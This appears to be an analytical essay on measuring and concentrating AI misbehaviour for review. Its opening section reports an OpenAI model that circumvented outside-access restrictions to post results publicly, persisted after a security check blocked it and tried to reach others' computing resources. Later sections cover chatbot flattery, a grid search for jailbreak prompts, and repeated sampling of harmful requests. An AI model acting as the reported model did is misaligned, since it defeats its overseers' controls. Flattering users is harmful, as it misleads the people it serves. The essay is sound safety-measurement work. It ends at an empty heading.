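A low rate of misbehavior in existing models does not guarantee a low rate in the next one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and the company suspended access.

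In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and submitted the results publicly. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and persisted after a security check blocked it.

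These examples suggest that a model that keeps trying for an hour has more chances to break a rule than one that stops at the first obstacle. Counting incidents per run would therefore make long-running models look worse than counting them per hour of work would. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the risk per hour may rise as a run goes on. Short evaluations would miss both the additional chances to break a rule and any rise in hourly risk.

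Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed case was an unsuccessful attempt to connect, without good reason, to other employees' computing resources.

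The replay is a limited test of whether acting on known trouble spots helps. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the safeguards were likely to work better here than on new kinds of misbehavior. The company also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number of runs in those weeks, or a comparison group without the new safeguards, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the safeguards caused.

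Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them (so at least ten) from May or June. If cases were equally likely at any time from January to mid-October, we would expect about four in any two months, so the cluster is unlikely to be due to chance.

The long-running model is a plausible cause, since the problems that led OpenAI to suspend it came to light at around the same time. But the cluster could also appear because staff investigating one alarming model searched that period's records more thoroughly, or because later incidents may take months to reach the public. Agents may also have done more work in those months. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the 19 are not a full count of what went wrong.

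The number of incidents and hours of work for each model in each month would help distinguish between these explanations. If the new model was the cause, it should have had more incidents per hour than older models working in the same weeks under the same monitor. If closer scrutiny was the cause, recorded incidents should have risen for the older models too.

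## Personal conversations with chatbots: differences between topics and users

People also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, take a job or move to another city. A common kind of misbehavior in these conversations is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of answering honestly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude did this in different topics.

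Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, not counting requests for facts or general opinions. The share may be higher for other chatbots. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, puts life advice at nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations, though the two sources may define it differently.

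### How Anthropic judged flattery

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Typical failures included agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Staff checked a small number of the judge's verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A check this small can catch major errors, but it can't show that the judge was equally strict on every topic.

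How strictly a judge defines flattery matters most for spirituality. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that when users asked for tarot or astrological readings, Claude sometimes played the fortune teller and predicted what they hoped for. Some of those users probably wanted a performance and knew it was one, but others may have been using the reading to make a real decision, such as whether to marry. A judge that counts both cases as flattery will give spirituality a higher rate than one that counts only the second.

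### Half of the flattery in a sixth of the conversations

The judge found flattery in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations. According to ThePrint, spirituality made up less than 5%, and there were three times as many conversations about relationships as about spirituality, so spirituality's share was about 4%. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

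| Topic | Share of guidance conversations | Rate of flattery | Conversations with flattery | Share of all flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 1,130 | 33% |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | 570 | 17% |
| All other topics | about 84% | about 5% | 1,690 | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 9% | 3,390 | 100% |

Chance can't explain the clustering. If every topic had the same 9% rate of flattery, about 407 of the roughly 4,500 conversations about relationships would have included it, give or take 20. The actual number was 1,130.

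Still, the flattery was much less concentrated than 80/20. The two worst topics accounted for only half of it, and the rest was spread unevenly over subjects such as careers and money. The Diff's *The secret demand map*, a guide for startup founders that compiles figures from the study, puts the rate for health at 2.9%. If that is right, and no topic besides the worst two exceeded the 9% average, the topics needed to cover 80% of the flattery would make up between 46% and 57% of guidance conversations.

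A reviewer who read only relationship conversations would find flattery 2.8 times as often as one who read guidance conversations at random. The gain over reading all of Claude's conversations at random is much larger for a reviewer looking specifically for flattery in relationship conversations, since only about one conversation in 570 was of that kind. But Anthropic looked for flattery only in conversations where people sought guidance. Claude may also have overpraised essays and business plans, so these figures don't show what share of all its flattery occurred in relationship conversations.

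Anthropic included each user only once, so no one person could dominate the results the way one developer did in Transluce's coding data. As a result, it is impossible to tell whether some people receive flattery repeatedly.

### Longer conversations and more pushback

Conversations about relationships were long, at 22 turns on average, while those about parenting averaged fewer than seven, according to ThePrint. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to flatter. If each turn carries the same independent risk p, the probability of at least one flattering reply in n turns is

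1 − (1 − p)^n

If each turn has about a 1.3% chance of including flattery, a 22-turn conversation has a 25% chance of including it at least once. A seven-turn conversation has about a 9% chance, which matches the overall average. Conversation length alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between relationship conversations and guidance conversations in general.

It is unclear whether conversation length explains the difference in flattery between topics. Conversations on the same topic vary in length, and flattery may itself keep people talking. Comparing relationship conversations with equally long ones about careers would show how much of the difference comes from the subject.

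Anthropic emphasizes a different cause, that users push back against Claude more in conversations about relationships. They did so in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

On these figures, pushback explains very little of the gap. If pushback doubles the rate of flattery from 9% to 18%, then pushback in an extra six percentage points of conversations should raise that rate by only about half a point. The actual gap was about 18 points, since the rate in conversations on other topics was about 7%. Pushback could still explain more of the gap if its effect is stronger when the argument is about a partner or a friend, whose side of the story Claude never hears.

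### The highest rate or the largest number

Anthropic chose to retrain its models on relationships, the topic with the most cases of flattery, rather than spirituality, which had the highest rate. This was probably the right target for a repair. Halving flattery about relationships would have prevented about 565 cases in this sample, almost as many as eliminating flattery about spirituality.

More generally, the benefit of repairing a topic is

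conversations × rate of flattery × share of cases the repair prevents × harm per case

On the first two terms, relationships outweigh spirituality by about two to one. Spirituality would be the better choice only if flattery there were more than twice as easy to prevent or more than twice as harmful. Anthropic has not ruled out the second possibility, and ThePrint quotes the company as hoping to extend the work to spirituality later.

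Under the same formula, a topic with a low rate could still come first. ThePrint reports that the study rated 81% of health conversations as having high or extremely high stakes. If the 2.9% rate is correct, the sample contained about 295 health conversations with flattery, roughly a quarter as many as for relationships. It is conceivable that bad advice about medication does about four times as much harm as bad advice about a partner, which is what it would take for health to come first.

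Reviewers would find more cases by reading conversations about spirituality, where the rate is about 38%, than conversations about relationships, where it is 25%. But if they want training examples, the spirituality cases may include many similar tarot readings, which would teach the model little about advising people on their marriages.

### Flattery in the next models

Anthropic collected the ways users had pressured Claude into flattery, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies for each conversation, and another instance of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's written principles for Claude's behavior.

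Flattery fell in the next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, both in relationship guidance and in guidance overall. When giving relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 had. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

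These results come from a stress test, not ordinary use. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered users, gave the new model part of each with the earlier replies presented as its own, and judged what it wrote next. This made it harder for the new model to avoid flattery, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said.

Choosing conversations that had already gone wrong also makes regression to the mean likely, because even the old model might not flatter the user every time if it were rerun on them. A fair comparison would rerun the old model from the same starting points, preferably using conversations that neither model had produced.

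Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between models. Flattery also fell in other topics. Training on relationships may have taught Claude to resist pressure in general, or some unrelated change may have reduced flattery everywhere. Anthropic could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship data and one without.

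If the improvement did spread to other topics, the choice of topic mattered less than the rates suggest, because one fix helped all of them. Flattery may also be as concentrated as it was before. If it halved in every topic, relationships would still account for a third of the cases. A new random sample of ordinary conversations would show whether the same two topics still lead.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

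An earlier study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used a broader definition of harm. The researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' values with the model's, or lead users to hand over important personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does afterwards.

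A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Severe cases involving false beliefs were the most common type of severe case, but they occurred in only 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million.

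Moderate and severe cases together varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software made up about 40% of conversations, so it contributed at most 0.4 cases per 100 conversations overall. Conversations about relationships would match that if they made up only 5% of the traffic. Reviewers who skipped software would therefore have much less to read and would miss relatively few cases.

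Part of this difference comes from how often the opportunity arises, as with review rules in the coding data. Someone fixing a database query has little reason to ask whether they are a good person, so the model has little chance to make that judgment for them.

The judge is also less precise than its validation figures may suggest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a judge that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Mistaking mild for moderate, or the reverse, is an error of only one level, but it changes the counts in the table. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations.

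Relationships rank near the top in both studies, despite the different months and measures, which is modest evidence that chatbots have a lasting weakness on this topic. Health is less consistent, with one of the higher rates here but the lowest rate of flattery in the guidance study, if The Diff's figure is correct. This may be partly because the guidance study left out conversations in which nobody asked for personal advice. A ranking of topics for one kind of misbehavior may still be a poor guide to the ranking for another.

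Complaints would not have led reviewers to these conversations. In a separate set that users had submitted as feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. The most common way of distorting beliefs was validating what the user already thought, which people tend to like. Most of the false-belief patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified also got worse as the conversation went on. Reviewers would do better to sample long conversations and read the later parts than to wait for a thumbs-down.

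Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The mix of people who send feedback may have changed, so the increase doesn't establish that Claude got worse.

### A few users with much of the emotional engagement

Most evidence about individual users concerns their own behavior rather than the model's misbehavior. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement, or "affective cues". They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most affective cues.

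These cues are concentrated among some users, but they don't measure misbehavior. A person who confides in ChatGPT every night will produce many of them even if every reply is honest and sensible. To find out whether these users also receive worse replies, researchers would have to judge the replies and compare rates of misbehavior per conversation.

This group is still worth studying. The same rate of misbehavior could cause more harm among people who rely on the chatbot if a bad reply hurts them more. The researchers also surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. In the trial, the effect of voice conversations on well-being depended partly on people's initial emotional state and their total time using the chatbot.

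Sharma and colleagues come closer to connecting users' emotions with the model's conduct. They found higher rates of disempowerment potential in conversations where users seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude or strongly attached to it. But the same model rated both the user's state and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have raised both ratings. Some definitions also overlap. A user who leaves many decisions to Claude counts as a severe case of handing over decisions and may well count as dependent too.

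Heavy use alone is a crude way to choose whom to monitor. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. A team that ranked accounts only by message count would pick out many busy programmers. Emotional conversations made up only 2.9% of Claude's use in a study Anthropic published in June 2025.

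With records that follow individuals over time, researchers could run a better test, a split-half test of whether the same people keep receiving the most flattery. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected about 140,000 prompts from 52 people to study how they hand personal judgments to chatbots, and found that they did so more over time, often without being aware of it. But 52 volunteers are too few to find a rare group of high-risk users, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. In a pilot that year, Anthropic ran analyses designed by three outside research groups and gave them aggregate results. A company could count repeated flattery per user in the same way, without anyone outside it reading a private conversation.

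## Questions on which many models fail alike

Asking many models the same questions can show whether a weakness is specific to one model or shared by all of them. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that hospitals can run on their own computers. A wrong diagnosis is usually a mistake rather than a deception, but a doctor who follows it may harm a patient.

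Before the test, a radiologist reviewed each of the 865 answer options and labeled it high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, unsafe, was for options that directly supported a dangerous diagnosis or recommendation. A model made a high-risk error when it chose a wrong option labeled high-risk.

Every model answered the questions under six conditions. In one, it received only the question and the options. In two others, it also received a clinician's short explanation of why the correct answer was right, alone or with one distracting sentence added. The other three supplied material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference: a set of retrieved passages, a report that another AI system had compiled, or as many passages as the model could accept.

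### Fifteen questions with almost half of the high-risk errors

When given no evidence, the models made high-risk errors in 12.0% of their answers, or about 816 in total. The 15 worst questions made up 7.5% of the benchmark but accounted for 374 of these errors, or 46%. The rate of high-risk errors on those questions ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%.

Chance can't explain this. No model could make a high-risk error on 62 of the questions, because they had no high-risk option. If the 816 errors had fallen at random on the other 138 questions, the 15 with the most errors would have had about 18% of them.

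The next table gives the results in the other conditions for the same 15 questions, which were chosen based on the results in the condition without evidence. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for each question.

| Condition | High-risk errors, all questions | High-risk errors, same 15 questions | Share of all high-risk errors on those 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 12.0% | 73% | 46% |
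| Retrieved passages | 9.6% | 61% | 48% |
| Compiled report | 10.3% | 63% | 46% |
| As many passages as possible (32 models) | 11.0% | 61% | 42% |
| Clinician's explanation | 2.6% | 19% | 55% |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 3.5% | 28% | 59% |

The share barely falls in any condition, whereas the worst Californian road segments lost more than half of their share of crashes in the next period. Luck has little effect here because 34 models answered each question. But the same models answered in every condition, so the table shows only that the clusters persist when the evidence changes. It doesn't show whether they would persist in new models.

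Ranking by topic would have been less useful. Nuclear medicine had the highest rate of high-risk errors without evidence, at 31% across 11 questions. Three of those 11 are among the worst 15 questions, and without them the rate would be about 11%, slightly below the average for the whole benchmark.

The ranking also depends on which harm one counts. A reviewer who checked only the 15 worst questions would have found almost half of the high-risk errors but none of the roughly 120 unsafe answers that the models gave when answering without evidence.

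### Hard questions or bad questions

All 34 models got the same two of the 15 questions wrong. On two questions, more than 60% of the models made a high-risk error in every condition, even after reading the explanation of the correct answer. These questions may be very hard, but the errors could also come from the wording, the explanation or the answer key. On another question, the clinician's explanation raised the high-risk error rate from 29% to 53%, while retrieved passages lowered it to 9%. Flawed tests produced much of the cheating by coding agents, so a person should probably check such questions before anyone attributes the errors to the models.

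The order of the options may matter too. The first option was wrong in 12 of the 15 questions, and in nine of those 12 it was the most common wrong answer. With three wrong options per question, by chance it would be the most common wrong answer in about four. Models may favor the first option when they are unsure, or the question writers may have tended to list the most tempting wrong answer first. Shuffling the options would show which explanation is right.

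The labels are another source of doubt. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, called 69% of the options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. They agreed on 60% of options, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second radiologist gave a high-risk label to most of the options the first had called high-risk, and to many others.

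Broader labels would probably make the errors look less concentrated. The models gave about 1,800 wrong answers without evidence, with at most 34 possible per question. If every wrong answer counted as high-risk, any 15 questions could account for at most about 28% of them.

### How much the evidence matters

The clinician's explanation cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, and all 34 models improved. Wind and colleagues calculate that the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk error rates, while model family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 8%.

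This comparison understates how much the choice of model matters. The 8% leaves out differences between models in the same family, and those models vary widely in size. The clinician also wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, which nobody could do for a new patient. The average rate stayed between 9.6% and 12.0% in the four conditions without such an explanation, so most of the 45% must come from the two conditions with one.

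Shared evidence can also cause models to fail together. Every model received the same compiled report for a given question. On one question, the report raised the high-risk error rate from 29% to 91%, and on another it lowered the rate from 62% to zero. When the researchers added a single distracting sentence to the explanation for a question about the chest, the rate rose from 3% to 53%. A hospital that connects several models to one search system should therefore check what the system retrieves, since one misleading report could affect every model.

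### Why voting gives weak protection

An obvious safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority answer. This works best when the models make different mistakes. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models, one of which combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Without evidence, these were wrong on 20.1%, 17.1% and 11.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on

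0.201 × 0.171 × 0.116 = 0.4%

of questions, or less than one in the whole benchmark. In fact, they chose the same wrong option on 7% of questions, or 14 of the 200. The majority was right on 85.5%, when independent errors would have given about 93%.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

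Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two voters are always right or wrong together. With ρ = 0.3, 15 models are equivalent to only 2.9 independent voters, and adding more models could never raise that above 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same limit and compares such a group to an echo chamber.

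The problem occurs in law as well as medicine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

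Comparing a group's vote with its best member is somewhat unfair, because a hospital must choose its model before seeing the results. The groups in the radiology study did make fewer high-risk errors than the average of all 34 models. Voting also works better when wrong answers can take many forms, as in open-ended mathematics problems. Models that get such a problem wrong tend to give different answers, so the right answer can get the most votes even if fewer than half of the models find it.

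Agreement between models is also a poor guide to which answers a person should check. When a group of three models answered without evidence, about a third of their wrong answers were unanimous. For the group with DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose to 69% when the models read retrieved passages. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed all of these unanimous errors. A model's own consistency is only slightly more helpful. On a scale where 100% means a model gives the same answer every time it is asked, the average was 95% for correct answers and 88% for high-risk errors.

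### Mapping failures on a grid of prompts

The radiology questions are separate points, and we can infer little from them about the prompts in between. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, looked for whole regions of prompts that draw harmful answers. They describe each prompt by how indirect it is, from a plain request to a metaphor, and by how much authority the user claims, from none to an administrator's. Dividing each scale into 25 steps gives a grid of 625 cells.

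The search starts with 100 prompts and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt already on the grid and alter it, for example by rephrasing it or changing the authority it claims.
2. Send it to the model under test.
3. Have two judges score the reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and keep the highest score.
4. Have another model place the prompt on the grid, and store it if it scores higher than the prompt already in that cell.

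A cell fails if its stored prompt scores above 0.5. The map therefore shows the worst prompt the search found in each cell, not how often ordinary prompts in that cell cause failures.

With 15,000 prompts per model, the search filled 394 cells for Llama 3 8B, and 370 of them failed. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 cells failed, and most of the failures were among direct requests and those claiming the most authority. None of GPT-5-Mini's 452 filled cells failed.

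Five other models had a smaller budget of 3,000 prompts each. The table shows how many cells failed for one or more of them. The bottom row gives the numbers we would expect if each model's failing cells were scattered at random over the grid.

| Models for which the cell failed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 64 | 43 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| Expected by chance | 254 | 102 | 20 | 2 | under 1 |

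These counts add up to 193. Munshi and colleagues report another 296 cells that no model "exploited" and don't explain the remaining 136 of the 625. Most likely, the search reached those 136 cells but found no reply above 0.5, and never reached the 296. The published coverage and overlap figures fit this explanation only roughly, so a counting error is also possible.

The paper measures overlap between two models as the number of cells on both maps divided by the number on either. This overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. These figures seem to include every cell the search filled, even those that did not fail, so they partly measure whether the search reached the same cells for both models. For failing cells alone, the counts in the table imply an average overlap of about 0.42, compared with about 0.09 by chance.

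Even that figure partly reflects the method, because a cell can count as failing only if the search reaches it. On GPT-OSS-20B, another search method filled 395 cells, compared with the 227 above, but only 73 of them failed. The model that placed prompts on the grid may also have favored certain scores. The 12 most severe cells shared by all five models lie in just five of the 25 rows and five of the 25 columns.

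It is unclear whether acting on such a map helps. Munshi and colleagues tried three general defenses on Llama 3 8B, and between 27% and 77% of the failing cells still failed afterwards. But the search results vary widely between runs. For Mistral Large 3, the number of failing cells averaged 146 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77. Some of the cells that stopped failing could therefore reflect regression to the mean.

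### Will the next model fail on the same questions?

In the radiology test without evidence, the average model made high-risk errors on 11 of the 15 worst questions and on 13 of the other 185. If a new model resembled the ones tested, those 15 questions would reveal about six times as many high-risk errors as 15 chosen at random.

Stronger models share fewer of these errors. Gemma 4 31B, among the newest in the study, made only ten high-risk errors on the whole benchmark, so it must have avoided at least five of the 15. The errors that stronger models still make may be shared, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found substantially more agreement among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. Accurate models may agree more partly because they pick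 the wrong answer closest to the right one.

Sharing a developer made no visible difference to how much models overlapped on the prompt grid. The overlap was largest between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies, and lower among the three Claude models.

Whether GPT-5-Mini is evidence against transfer depends heavily on the failure threshold. None of its cells failed, but with a threshold of 0.4, at least 70% of its filled cells would have. Its scores averaged 0.47, and the maximum was exactly 0.50 under three different search methods, which may be a quirk of the scoring.

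Gaps in training data could explain why failures carry over from one model to another. *FailureAtlas*, a system that searches for simple concepts that image generators draw wrongly, found more than 247,000 groups of errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and linked such failures to scarce training data. Language models trained on much the same text, including new ones, may lack the same rare cases. Software projects have less in common, which may be why fault predictors built for one project rarely worked on another.

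A proper test would rank the questions by how often older models fail them, then check how well that ranking predicts newer models' failures. Wind and colleagues have published the outputs of their models, which were released between April 2024 and April 2026, so anyone could run this test on existing data.

### From benchmark questions to real use

A benchmark counts every question equally, but some diagnoses are more common than others in practice. A model that gets a condition wrong 2% of the time will make about 20 errors in 1,000 cases of it. The model can make at most one error on a condition that appears once, even if that condition looks far more dangerous on the benchmark.

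The models read written descriptions and answered multiple-choice questions, whereas radiologists work from images and write their findings in free text. The question writers chose plausible wrong options, which may have led many models to the same mistake. Without a list of options, the models might make more varied errors or miss the diagnosis more often. The study included no closed commercial models.

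A hospital could get a better ranking by randomly sampling its own cases and recording how often each kind occurs and how often the model makes a harmful error on it. The 15 questions would still be a useful quick check before installing a new model, once a radiologist had confirmed that the questions and answers were sound.

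## Rare harmful answers across many prompts

The same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next, because a language model normally picks each word at random, in proportion to probabilities it has computed. A map that labels each prompt safe or unsafe leaves out this variation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often such harmful answers occur. Their results are the strongest evidence against a sharp line between safe and unsafe prompts.

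### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safety training. Each model answered every request once deterministically, always choosing the most probable next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

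| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one deterministic try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one of the 313 requests on a single try and to 56 of them with 10,000 tries. Small samples can also produce the wrong safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but their order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found the same rise in harmful answers with repeated sampling on four other sets of harmful prompts.

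With this many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce such results by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would still seem to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. But even if every harmful answer recorded for Olmo-3-7B was a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would make just 18% of requests to the other models seem to draw a harmful answer. Judge errors could explain much of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B only if its refusals were harder to judge than Olmo-3-7B's.

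A clean record also doesn't prove that a request is safe. If a model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, the risk per try could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the same rule that applied to OpenAI's monitoring data.

### Query risk and the chance of an incident

Query risk is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when sampled once. For a prompt c,

Q(c) = P(h(x, c) = 1)

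where x is an answer that the model generates at random, and h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. As with flattery over the turns of a conversation, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − Q)^n.

If each query has a one-in-a-million risk of causing an incident, a million queries will cause one incident on average. The chance of at least one is only 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one takes about three million queries. People often assume that an incident is certain after a million. Angell and colleagues make this mistake in a footnote, where they approximate the chance of an incident as the number of queries times the risk per query (n × Q). That approximation works only when the product is far below 1.

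### Widespread and concentrated at the same time

Harmful answers can be possible on most prompts while a few prompts hold most of the risk. Suppose one prompt out of 100 has a query risk of 10% and the other 99 have a risk of 0.01% each. If people ask every prompt equally often, the first accounts for

0.1 / (0.1 + 99 × 0.0001) = 91%

of the expected harm. Yet with 10,000 samples per prompt, about 63% of the other 99 would draw at least one harmful answer. A tester who counted prompts with any harmful answer would call the problem widespread, and one who counted harmful answers would call it concentrated.

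Expected harm also depends on how often people use each prompt. If they used the 99 low-risk prompts a thousand times as often as the risky one, the low-risk prompts would account for 99% of the expected harm.

The percentages in the table above count a request with one harmful answer the same as a request with thousands, so they don't measure how concentrated the risk was. A smaller test on a subset of 100 requests gives some idea. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 of them within 100 tries. A request with a 1% risk per try would get a harmful answer within 100 tries 63% of the time, so probably no more than about a sixth of requests had a risk that high. Since 74% of requests got a harmful answer within 10,000 tries, most of those must have had risks much lower than 1%.

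Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the share of prompts with a harmful answer keeps rising for so long. For any one prompt, the chance of seeing no harm in k tries is (1 − Q)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over many prompts falls more slowly, because prompts with tiny risks hold out for thousands of tries. In data on repeated jailbreak attempts against 159 harmful prompts, the average success rate for most models followed

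−log(success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

If b is 0.5, for example, halving the small share of prompts that have not yet drawn a harmful answer takes four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern requires a particular surplus of prompts with risks near zero. One version of Llama 3 8B had no such surplus. Every prompt drew a harmful answer within the number of attempts allowed, and the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts.

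All of these prompts asked for something harmful, so the results don't show that ordinary prompts are risky. When Angell and colleagues studied sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), they used 20 leading questions for each, because a typical innocent prompt has a negligible chance of producing either. Harmful requests may therefore be a context worth monitoring, even if no clear line divides the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

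### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling needs many answers to estimate a small risk. With n answers and a true risk of Q, the standard error is about 1/√(nQ) as a fraction of the true risk. For a risk of one in 10,000, reducing that fraction to 10% takes about a million answers to a single prompt. Importance sampling can need far fewer. It draws answers from another distribution in which harm is more common, then weights each answer to correct for the change in distribution.

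Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability of that answer under the other distribution. The query risk is the total probability of all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

Q = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers drawn from q. With k such answers, the estimate is therefore

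Q̂ = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true risk on average, provided that q can produce every harmful answer the model can.

Suppose the true risk is 0.01%, and every harmful answer is a thousand times as likely under q, so that 10% of draws from q are harmful. A sample of 1,000 draws would contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate would be 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 0.001%. An ordinary sample of 1,000 answers would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

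The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × [Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − Q²]

It grows very large when q(x) is tiny for a harmful answer that the model gives relatively often. Suppose half of the harmful answers in the example take a form that q produces only once in a million draws. Nearly every sample of 1,000 draws will miss this form and give an estimate of half the true risk. About one sample in a thousand will include it, with a weight of 50, and overestimate the risk by a factor of about 500. The average over many samples is still correct, but a tester with one sample has no warning that its estimate is wrong.

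Long answers make this worse, because the weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If each token is 1% more likely under the model than under q, the weight of a 500-token answer is about 145.

The ideal distribution would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal Q, and the variance would be zero. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues approximated it with an altered copy of each model, blended with the original to keep the two distributions close. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models.

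### How accurate the estimates are

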